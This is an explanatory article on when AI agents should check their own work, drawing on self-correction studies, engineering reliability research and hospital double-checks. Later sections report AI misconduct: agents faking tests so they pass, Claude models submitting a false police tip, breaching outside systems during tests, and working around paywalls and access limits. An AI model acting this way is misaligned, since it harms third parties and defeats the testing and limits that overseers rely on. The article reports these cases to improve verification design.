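A complete answer is better for a user than a missing one, but the harness can prompt the model to finish its answer without also prompting it to reconsider everything else.

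### Results across 29 models

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* compared first and revised answers from 29 open models. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about a passage, school maths, and deciding whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell most often on the passage questions, in 20 of 28 combinations, compared with 10 of 28 for school maths and 9 of 26 for causal claims.

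The largest gains and losses often contained both kinds of change:

- On school maths, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 answers and spoiled 44. Its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but it had spoiled 19% of the answers it first got right.
- On passage questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159.
- On school maths, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 and spoiled 31. It had been right on 1,220 of 1,319 problems, so it had few errors left to repair.

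The study counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of these repairs may have fixed only the formatting. Many of Phi's traces also reached the token limit before the model finished reasoning.

The study also tested gates that used only the first answer to determine whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on passage questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal claims, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. These results are exploratory, because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on data it hadn't been tuned on.

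A company should therefore compare a gate with both never revising and always revising, because a gate that works better than never revising may still work worse than always revising.

### Losing a right answer by continuing to think

A model can also go from a right answer to a wrong one without anyone asking it to look again. *Thinking Past the Answer* uses the term "harmful overthinking" for cases where the model could have answered correctly partway through its reasoning but finishes with a wrong answer. In "verbose overthinking", the extra reasoning wastes tokens but the answer stays right.

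In the study, models had to answer after every line of their reasoning traces. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 finished with the right answer 55.8% of the time. It would have scored 77.9% if it had stopped the first time a forced answer was right. On the 2025 AIME, the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%. For a second model, InternS1, the gaps on the two tests were 20 and 33 percentage points.

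Nobody can achieve these gains in practice, because stopping at the right moment requires knowing the right answer. The gaps are also partly due to luck. GPQA questions have four options, and a model that switches between them over more than a hundred lines will probably reach the right one at some point. Luck is a less likely explanation on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999. In the study's tests with images, harmful overthinking was also more common when the model had to write its own answer than when it chose from a list.

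Forced answers differ from answers that a model reached and then abandoned. Kang and colleagues counted only answers that appeared in the trace without prompting, and found that reasoning after the first one slightly raised accuracy overall. An interrupted model may make a good guess long before it has grounds to settle on it. So the two studies don't conflict, but the larger figures shouldn't be read as the rate at which a deliberate check breaks correct work.

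Stopping sooner didn't solve the problem. In the tests with images, one rule ended the reasoning when the forced answer had stayed the same for five consecutive lines. This roughly halved trace length, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The rule sometimes stopped a model after it had switched away from the right answer and before it could switch back.

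In 4,842 traces with images, most of the losses came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic, and few came from arithmetic slips. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase. Rechecking arithmetic wouldn't have caught that error, but comparing the final answer with the explanation might have.

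### Stronger models

Stronger models have fewer errors left to repair, and those errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of the errors made by GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. Over three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 repaired 68% of its errors, while DeepSeek repaired 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. The proposed explanation is that careful rereading can catch an arithmetic slip but not a misunderstanding of the problem. The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also found that reasoning models gained little from additional self-correction and took much longer.

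*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Google's Gemini Pro. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Gemini Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%, because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong. If it had started at 90% accuracy, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 23 percentage points.

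*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra. Each model chose one of four designs for a system that runs language models on servers. A simulator recommended one of the designs, but the researchers had put a flaw in the simulator, such as ignoring the fact that several data transfers share a connection. In half of the problems, the flaw made the recommendation wrong. In the other half, it distorted the simulator's predictions, but the recommended design was still the best. After choosing, each model had one turn to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered.

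Each model attempted 58 problems three times, for a total of 174 attempts. During the review, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 31 wrong choices and broke 10 correct ones, which raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra fixed 17 and broke 15, so its 174 reviews produced only two more correct choices, a gain of one percentage point.

In about a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw, the model still made the wrong choice. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two best models, identified it almost every time but sometimes abandoned a sound recommendation because of it. Their reviews helped mainly by restoring recommendations they had wrongly rejected at first. A check that finds a real defect can therefore still do harm if the model changes a conclusion that the defect doesn't affect.

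These figures don't isolate the effect of thinking again. During the review, the models could open files they had skipped earlier, and the request to name a flaw may have made them more likely to report one. The study also covers only one kind of engineering decision.

### Tasks that favour a second look

A second look works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. Stav and colleagues used SAT puzzles, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. After a second look, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini Pro's rose from 97% to 100%. Across all five models, the second look turned correct answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% on the reasoning and expert-knowledge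 tests.

The same pattern appeared within a broad set of reasoning tasks. Two language models rated how easy each task's answers were to verify, and those rated easier to verify tended to gain more from a second look. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. Tasks that needed more reasoning also tended to gain more. On tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, second looks did nothing or made the answers worse. These ratings are only a rough guide because they came from models.

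A staff rota that must satisfy twelve written rules is a good candidate for a self-check, because the model can go through the rules one at a time. Self-checking is poorly suited to a choice between two reasonable slogans, since the model has nothing definite to test and may just replace one acceptable slogan with another. Claude Haiku 4.5 did something similar in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that should lead another to certain words. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. A rate this high suggests that the model is starting again instead of checking.

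### Prompts that favour a second look

The wording of a review request affects how often a model fixes errors and how often it breaks correct answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* gave 11 models the same first answers to questions about passages and tested five different instructions for reviewing them. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, while more forceful requests to switch answers added more errors than corrections.

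An instruction can also make a model too cautious about changing its answers. In the same study, OLMo-3-7B had to decide whether to keep or change each of its answers to the school maths problems. The original answer stood unless the model gave a clear reason to change it. The model changed none of its 533 right answers to wrong ones, but it also fixed none of its 786 wrong answers, so the check used tokens without improving accuracy.

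Prompts that help a model fix wrong answers in tests can do harm in ordinary work. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after a model's mistake often led the model to correct it. But every answer in that test contained a planted error, so the test could measure only how often the model fixed errors. If 95% of a model's answers are right, "Wait" will mostly follow right answers, and the prompt's value will depend on whether the model keeps them.

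Asking a model to look for a particular kind of flaw has a similar limitation. When Hwang and colleagues told three models to compare the simulator's code with its specification, two found the flaw much more often, but their choices didn't consistently improve. A better instruction would also have the model check whether the flaw changes the answer. For the staff rota, the model could name the broken rule, show the shift that breaks it, and change only that shift.

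## Choosing a check that will not repeat the original mistake

A second check is of little use if it misses the same errors as the first. When a company adds one, it should ask how many errors the new check would catch that the existing one misses.

### What independence is worth

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 wrong results, and a check misses 10% of them, so 100 get through. A second check also misses 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, meaning that an error missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other, the second misses 10 of those 100, so together they miss 1% of the original errors.

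But some errors may get past both checks for the same reason. Two reviewers with the same outdated price list will both approve a quote at the old price. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple way to allow for it, called the beta-factor model. The model splits each safeguard's failure rate, Q, into two parts. A share β of the failures has a common cause, which makes all the safeguards fail at once. The remaining failures happen independently. For two checks, this gives:

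**share of errors that both miss = β·Q + ((1 − β)·Q)²**

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and 30% of those misses have a common cause, both checks miss 3% of errors for that shared reason. Each also misses another 7% independently, so both miss the same error by chance in 7% × 7%, or 0.49%, of cases. Together they miss 3.49% of errors, so about 35 out of 1,000 wrong results get through, instead of the 10 expected if all misses were independent.

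| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks miss | Three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A third check of the same kind barely helps once the common cause accounts for most of the errors that get through. A less accurate check can be a better choice if it fails for different reasons. Pairing the first check with one that misses 30% of errors, independently of the first, leaves 3% of errors undetected, which is better than the 3.49% above.

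The model is crude because it assumes a common cause always defeats every safeguard. Nuclear analysts usually prefer a more detailed version, but the versions are the same when there are only two safeguards.

The NRC's handbook also lists what makes components fail together, including a shared environment, design, manufacturer or maintenance routine. Even equipment of different types can share a weak part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The handbook warns that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. The same caution applies to AI models from different companies, which may have learned from much of the same text.

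### Programs that failed together

One old idea for making software safer is to have several people write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran one million more tests on each program and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had tested heavily.

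Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than others. Program 8 failed on 323 tests, and program 20, from the other university, failed on every one of them. Program 20 passed all 53 tests that program 9 failed. Comparing results with program 20 would therefore have exposed every failure of program 9, but would have exposed program 8's failures only where the two wrong results differed.

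About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding caused wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

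Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for the mistakes that programmers shared. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, and the programmers did name similar parts as the most difficult. Alternatively, compilers and tests may remove most of the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the shared ones. If so, a second round of similar checks is most likely to miss the errors that survived the first.

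The experiment covered one small program. Supporters of the method criticised it, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the versions may be less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless. The question matters again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce and people have started experimenting with them, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

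### Nurses who check each other's work

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, each nurse works out the drug, dose and other details separately. In a primed one, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "This is 5 mg, isn't it?"

Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how the doses had been checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

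The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent one for only 1%, or 36 doses. They skipped or didn't finish the check for the rest. Double-checking was not significantly associated with errors on these doses. The best estimate was an 11% reduction in the odds of an error, but the plausible range was from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether that kind works better.

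Other evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found only three of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. But in a simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses did.

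In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. About 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check, and 30% thought that some colleagues relied too much on the second person. Yet 94% were convinced that their unit's double-checks were beneficial.

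### Checking only the riskiest drugs

Hospitals might get more from double-checks by saving them for high-risk drugs. In Westbrook and colleagues' study, double-checking was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 26% of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors were potentially less serious. A check may work better when someone has a reason to make it. But the researchers didn't assign these checks at random, so the nurses who chose them may have been more careful to begin with.

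The time double-checking takes is a stronger argument for being selective. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Schwappach and colleagues cite an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking. If both sets of figures applied to the same hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That much time could be justified for chemotherapy but would be hard to justify for vitamins. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, recommends requiring independent double-checks in higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them.

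There is little direct evidence that this reduces errors. *Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 89 Italian hospital units that treat newborns. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of high-risk drugs only, 24 reported at least five medication errors a year. Only 8 of the 30 units that checked every drug reported that many. The researchers think selective checks detect more errors. That is possible, because units with electronic reporting systems also reported more errors, but the selective units may have made more mistakes.

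### Why a model repeats its own mistake

A model that reviews its own work is like a nurse who was primed with an answer before checking it. If the model took "net sales" to mean gross sales the first time, it will probably do so again.

*Reflection or Re-Generation* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people revise answers. Five models and a group of non-experts answered questions, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to change it, with no new information. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% when they revised. No model gained more than half a percentage point, and four of the five got slightly worse. When guessing a film reviewer's rating from the review, people improved and every model got worse.

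In repeated runs on the multiple-choice questions, revising an answer was usually no better than generating a new one. The researchers argue that the first answer came from the question alone, so rereading that answer can't provide new information about the truth. The original models are old, but two newer GPT-5 models followed the same pattern. On film ratings, revision did harm partly because the instructions asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A more neutral version did less harm.

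But the argument about information leaves out effort. A model can find something it missed in a question by doing more work, as models did with the SAT puzzles when they tested a finished solution against each condition. A self-check is least likely to help when it repeats the original reasoning.

Detecting an error is also separate from correcting it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested three older models on maths problems they had got wrong. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong answers but corrected only 27% in one attempt. The test included no right answers, so GPT-3.5 may have tended to flag any answer as wrong. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and corrected 29%, presumably because it sometimes solved the problem afresh without detecting the mistake. When the models first tried to locate their errors, the correction rate fell to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Haiku, although DeepSeek's rose from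 5 of 30 errors to 8. The two weaker models may have been misled by their own wrong diagnoses.

Tao and colleagues tested whether models could correct their mistakes when told which answers were wrong but not which were right. With four options, a model that ruled out its first answer and guessed would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 corrected only about 17%. When told that an answer was right, all five models kept it at least 97% of the time. So even a check that always judges answers correctly may do more to protect right answers than to fix wrong ones, and fixing them may require a different source, such as a database or a stronger model.

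Models also changed other models' answers more often than their own, and the difference was larger than for people. The experiments by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues suggested that a model is more lenient towards an error presented as its own. But the instructions published by Tao and colleagues describe the earlier answer as another annotator's, so a model may also favour its own answer just because it finds the same reasoning convincing again. Relabelling the work as someone else's wouldn't solve that problem.

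### Different models with similar blind spots

A second model may have different weaknesses, but its errors aren't fully independent of the first model's. The five models in Tao and colleagues' study averaged 82% on the multiple-choice questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been wrong on about 4% of the questions, but their majority vote was wrong on 14.9%. The people in the study had a similar average, 83%, but their majority vote was wrong on only 9.7%. Some questions were probably harder for every model, as some parts of the radar problem were for every programmer. The models' vote was also less accurate than the best model, DeepSeek-R1, which was wrong on 5.2%.

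Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, found a weakness that many models share. They had models check scientific claims against clinical trial reports, tables and charts. In ordinary tests of this kind, a false claim has one obvious error, such as a changed number. The researchers added false claims whose most obvious part was true. For example, the claim might be that sales rose in two regions, and faster in the north, when the chart shows that they rose in both but faster in the south.

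All eight commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted more of these claims than of the ordinary false ones. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of the new ones. GPT-5.4 rejected 92.5% and 87.7%, respectively. When told to check every part of a claim, Gemini rejected more of the false claims but also more of the true ones. Listing the relevant facts didn't consistently help the models, but explaining how the facts related to each other did. For the sales claim, a reviewer could calculate both growth rates before judging the sentence.

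These are averages, so they don't show how often two models accepted the same false claim. A company can measure this on its own past errors. Suppose its usual check missed 40 of 200 known errors. Another model catches 80% of the 200, but only 16 of the 40 that the usual check missed. A simple test catches only half of the 200, but 28 of those 40. The test is the better second check because it catches more of the errors that currently get through.

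### Seven checks, from most alike to most different

Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but an agent writes code that gives it only to orders of more than $50. The table lists seven ways to check the code, roughly in order of how differently they are likely to fail.

| Check | How it would work here | What it still shares with the original work |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | The agent reads its code again | The model, the conversation and the earlier reasoning |
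| Solving by another route | The agent works out the charge for a few orders by hand and compares | The model and its reading of the request |
| Fresh context | A new session of the same model reviews the request and the code | The model's habits and gaps in knowledge |
| Another model | A model from another company does the review | Unclear wording in the request, and weaknesses common to many models |
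| Executable test | A program runs the code on orders of $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01 | The test writer's reading of the request |
| Real end state | The agent places a $50 order in a test copy of the shop and looks at the total | The agent's idea of what the total should be |
| A person | The shop's manager looks at some sample orders | Anything the agent told the manager beforehand |

This order is a judgement based on the evidence above, and it depends on the task. A test works very well for shipping charges but can't show whether a letter of condolence is tactful. A person may know an unwritten rule, such as free shipping not applying to furniture, but asking a person is usually the most expensive check. Two checks from distant rows will usually catch more mistakes than two from the same row.

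A new session that receives the agent's explanation along with its code is primed by that explanation. The UT Austin lecture *Cross-model verification* recommends that the model that built something shouldn't also give the final verdict on it. It also describes the idea that a reviewer benefits from the builder's diagnosis as a common misunderstanding. For a calculation, the reviewer can work out its own answer from the request and the sources before seeing the original. For an essay, it can read the request and the essay without the author's account of why the essay is good.

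A separate grader can help. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026), an account from the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, describes a grader that compared files Claude had produced with a written list of requirements. This raised the share of successful tasks by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That figure is the maximum from Anthropic's internal tests on one kind of work, so another company should expect less until it has measured its own gain.

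### Three kinds of test

Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, so the team needs checks that don't rely on people reading everything. Tests work well because an agent can write them quickly, and they then run as ordinary software, using few tokens. Osmani recommends three kinds.

A unit test covers one small part of a program, so it can pass even when the feature doesn't work. For example, every function in a checkout may be correct while the payment form fails to load. An end-to-end test fails in that case because it goes through the whole task as a user would, from putting an item in the basket to paying and reaching the confirmation page. It can also save a screenshot that shows which step went wrong.

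A property test starts with a statement that should always be true, such as "an account balance never goes below zero" or "retrying a refund doesn't pay the customer twice." A program then generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception.

Suppose an agent writes a function that splits a restaurant bill equally by dividing the total by the number of people and rounding each share to the nearest cent. The agent tries $10.00 among four people and $9.00 among three, and both results are right. A property test instead requires the shares to add up to the bill for any total and any number of people. It soon tries $10.00 among three people, who pay $3.33 each, or $9.99 altogether. The testing software then searches for a simpler failing case and finds one cent split among three people, who each pay nothing.

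The agent repairs the function by adding the leftover cents to the first few shares, which gives $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33. The test now passes, but it would also pass if the function charged the whole bill to the first person. A second property, that no two shares differ by more than a cent, rules that out. The two properties caught a mistake that the agent's own examples missed because they used bills that divide evenly.

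A differential test runs an old system and its replacement on the same inputs and compares the results. It is useful when the new system should behave exactly like the old one, as when a company moves its payroll to new software. Osmani recommends random inputs or a sample of real ones, along with a list of approved differences. Knight and Leveson used the same method to compare their 27 programs with a 28th. They acknowledged that it can't reveal a fault every version shares. An old payroll error would therefore pass the test if the new software copied it.

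### How tests mislead

freeCodeCamp's *How to Stop Letting AI Agents Fake Their Own Tests* warns that agents often write tests that pass whatever the code does. For the restaurant bill, such a test might check only that the function returns a list of numbers. Running a new test on the faulty code is a simple safeguard, because a useful test should fail there.

SE-ML's *Verification-First Engineering* points out that an agent may also write tests that match its code instead of the request. After writing the faulty bill function, it might add a test that expects three people to pay $3.33 each. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends saving the test before asking for the fix, then using the harness to stop the agent from editing that test.

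Writing the test first doesn't help if the test writer has misunderstood the request. If each diner wanted to pay for what they ate, the equal-split function would be wrong but would still satisfy both properties. The test writer should work from the original request, and someone who knows what the diners wanted may need to confirm the properties.

Osmani warns that if a test sometimes fails when nothing is wrong, agents learn to rerun it instead of fixing the code. If a test is slow, agents run it less often and on larger batches of changes, which makes it harder to find the change that caused a failure.

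Passing many tests can also give false confidence. All 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs passed their 200 random tests, but 21 later failed at least once. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests. The shipping mistake is even harder to find this way, because it affects only orders of exactly $50.00. A set of 200 random amounts up to $200 would have about a 1% chance of including $50.00, but a tester who had read the request would probably try that amount first.

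## Placing checks in a long task and knowing when to stop

An agent can test a small piece of work, such as code for a shipping charge, as soon as it finishes. In a longer task, it also has to decide when to check and when to stop checking. For example, an agent that makes 2,000 changes to a set of files could check after every change, only at the end, or somewhere in between.

### How far apart to put checks

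If the agent can undo every step, an unnoticed error mainly wastes the work the agent later builds on it. Checking more often limits that waste but takes more time and compute.

Let e be the chance that a step introduces an error, T the number of steps between checks, and k the cost of a check, measured in steps of work. Checking then costs k/T per step. An error can occur anywhere between two checks, so the agent does T/2 more steps on average before the next check finds it. If it has to redo all of those, then:

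**cost per step = k/T + e·T/2**

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where they are equal, which gives:

**T = √(2k/e)**

If a check takes as much work as 20 steps and one step in 1,000 introduces an error, the agent should check every √(2 × 20 × 1,000) = 200 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Rework, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
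| 100 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 800 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 |

A rough guess at the error rate e is good enough for choosing the spacing. Because the best spacing T depends on the square root of e, an estimate of e that is four times too high or too low puts the spacing off by a factor of two, which raises the total by only a quarter.

The formula comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), which dealt with computers that crashed during long jobs. Operators saved a job's state from time to time so they could restart it from the last save. On one IBM machine, a save took 15 seconds and failures came about 14.7 hours apart, so the best interval was 21 minutes. Engineers have used the formula for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*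 (2024).

Young noted that a job can often save only at the end of a stage, so the calculated interval is a target. An agent could likewise check at the nearest natural break, such as when a file is complete and its tests can run. Young also observed that failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. An agent that has just repaired an error should probably check again sooner than usual.

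The formula accounts only for rework. Before handing the work over, the agent should use the earlier rule to decide whether to run a final check, because any error that remains after the handover causes the full loss L.

### Errors that come to light late

A wrong figure in a spreadsheet, unlike a crash, can go unnoticed until someone checks it. *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula for spacing checks when only a check reveals an error. When a check finds one, the computer returns to its last save and repeats the whole stretch, so each error wastes T steps instead of T/2. This reduces the best spacing to √(k/e), where k now includes the work of saving. With the numbers above, that is 141 steps. An agent that can trace an error to the step where it began, and redo only the work from there, can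 still check every 200 steps.

Sometimes an error is detected long after it happens. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, proved that this delay increases the time lost to each error. It doesn't change the best spacing between saves, as long as someone can tell which save was the last good one, because saving more or less often doesn't shorten the delay.

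An unnoticed fault can leave a task with no good save. A company that keeps seven nightly backups, for example, will have only bad ones if a fault goes unnoticed for eight days. Running a reliable check before each save prevents this. Benoit, Herault and colleagues describe another scheme, which keeps an older save known to be good and deletes it only after a check shows that a newer one is also good.

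If a check misses half of the errors at random, an error goes undetected for one extra stretch on average, and the best spacing between checks in the original example falls from 200 steps to about 115. But if the check misses the same errors every time, running it more often won't find them.

A quick check between thorough ones can help even if it misses some errors. Suppose an agent has to return to its last save after an error, and it adds a check halfway through each stretch that takes one step and catches half of the errors. By Cavelan and colleagues' formula, it can then run the thorough check every 155 steps instead of every 141, and it spends about 4% fewer steps on checking and redoing work. False alarms, which the formula leaves out, could cancel this small gain.

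### Just before an irreversible action

A payment or a sent email can't be undone, so an agent should check it right before acting rather than rely on evenly spaced checks. A check afterwards can only find the damage, and a check long beforehand leaves time for new errors. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong and the agent confirms a payment plan 150 steps before it pays, there is a 14% chance of a new error in between.

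The check therefore belongs immediately before the action, when the agent has finished preparing and knows exactly what it is about to do. If several actions depend on each other, such as cancelling one flight and booking another, the agent should check all of them before it takes the first irreversible one. It should confirm five things:

- **The target.** The command will run on the test database and not the live one, or the payment will go to the right one of two suppliers with similar names.
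- **The scope.** If the request was about 40 customers and the command matches 4,000, something is wrong.
- **The permission.** Someone entitled to approve this action has approved it. The agent hasn't merely inferred that they would.
- **The freshness of the facts.** The address, price or account balance is still correct today.
- **A backup or a dry run.** Someone has restored the backup successfully, or the agent has done a dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it.

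Before acting, the agent needs to recheck only the remembered facts that the action depends on. Wang and colleagues tested this with a simulated phone assistant that remembered a contact, the state of the mobile connection, the Wi-Fi setting and the battery level. Their gate decided whether to check before sending a message based only on the contact and the connection. For changing the Wi-Fi setting, it used only the Wi-Fi setting and the battery level. When the researchers made one action's facts unreliable and the other's reliable, the gate checked before the risky action and let the safe one go ahead in all 500 cases.

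### Three incidents from 2026

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

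Rereading the instructions would probably not have stopped the model. The instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model mainly misjudged what it was permitted to do, acting as though anything the instructions didn't forbid was allowed. Checking the target might have helped, since the form went to a real police force investigating a real death, and so might checking whether the tip was true. The surest protection would have been a harness that blocked every form submission, because it would not have relied on the model's judgement.

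Fortune also reports that a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Comparing the action with the task just before submitting might have been enough to catch the mistake.

The other two incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it online.

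In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*, the model correctly concluded that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026. The model did check its target, but it used only its own reasoning and a false premise from the test.

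SecurityWeek reports that in a January 2026 test, only 1% of an early Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated organisation's systems, and that it never questioned whether it had permission. When asked afterwards, it consistently said that the test had authorised its actions.

Better judgement might have prevented both incidents, since a model can refuse a harmful step when it isn't sure the target is simulated. But an external check would have been more dependable. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so the partner or Anthropic could have caught the fault by checking before each run whether the test machine could reach the internet.

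Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that disclosed the false tip, also describes models that got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Checking that a command has the right address and number of records won't catch this, so the agent also has to check whether the step gets around a limit that someone set on purpose.

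Clearer task instructions would also help. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, adds that Anthropic might have avoided some of the failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on separate models that screen actions.

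### What developers tell agents about pausing

Developers write some of these checks into their agents' instructions. *Executing Actions with Care*, an unofficial copy of part of the instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, tells the agent to consider an action's "reversibility and blast radius", meaning how much it could affect. The agent may freely edit local files and run tests. Before an action that is risky, hard to reverse or affects shared systems, it should describe the action and ask the user to confirm. The stated reason is that pausing causes only a small delay, while lost work or an unintended message can do serious harm. Users can change this default by asking the agent to work more independently.

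Pausing for approval is a small burden only if it happens rarely. Someone who has to approve 80 actions a day may start approving them without reading, which defeats the purpose of the pauses. Anthropic offers an "auto mode" that replaces many of these approvals. A separate model checks each action just before it runs and is meant to block dangerous ones that the user didn't intend. The rest run without a prompt.

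Written guidance doesn't guarantee behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude using a published constitution that describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude, but acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the document. For the few actions that could do serious harm, it is safer for the harness to force a pause for a check than to rely on the model to pause on its own.

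### When to stop

After each check that passes, the agent should recalculate p and compare what the next check is expected to save with what it takes to run. It should stop when no remaining check is worth running. A check that only repeats the last one is almost never worth running.

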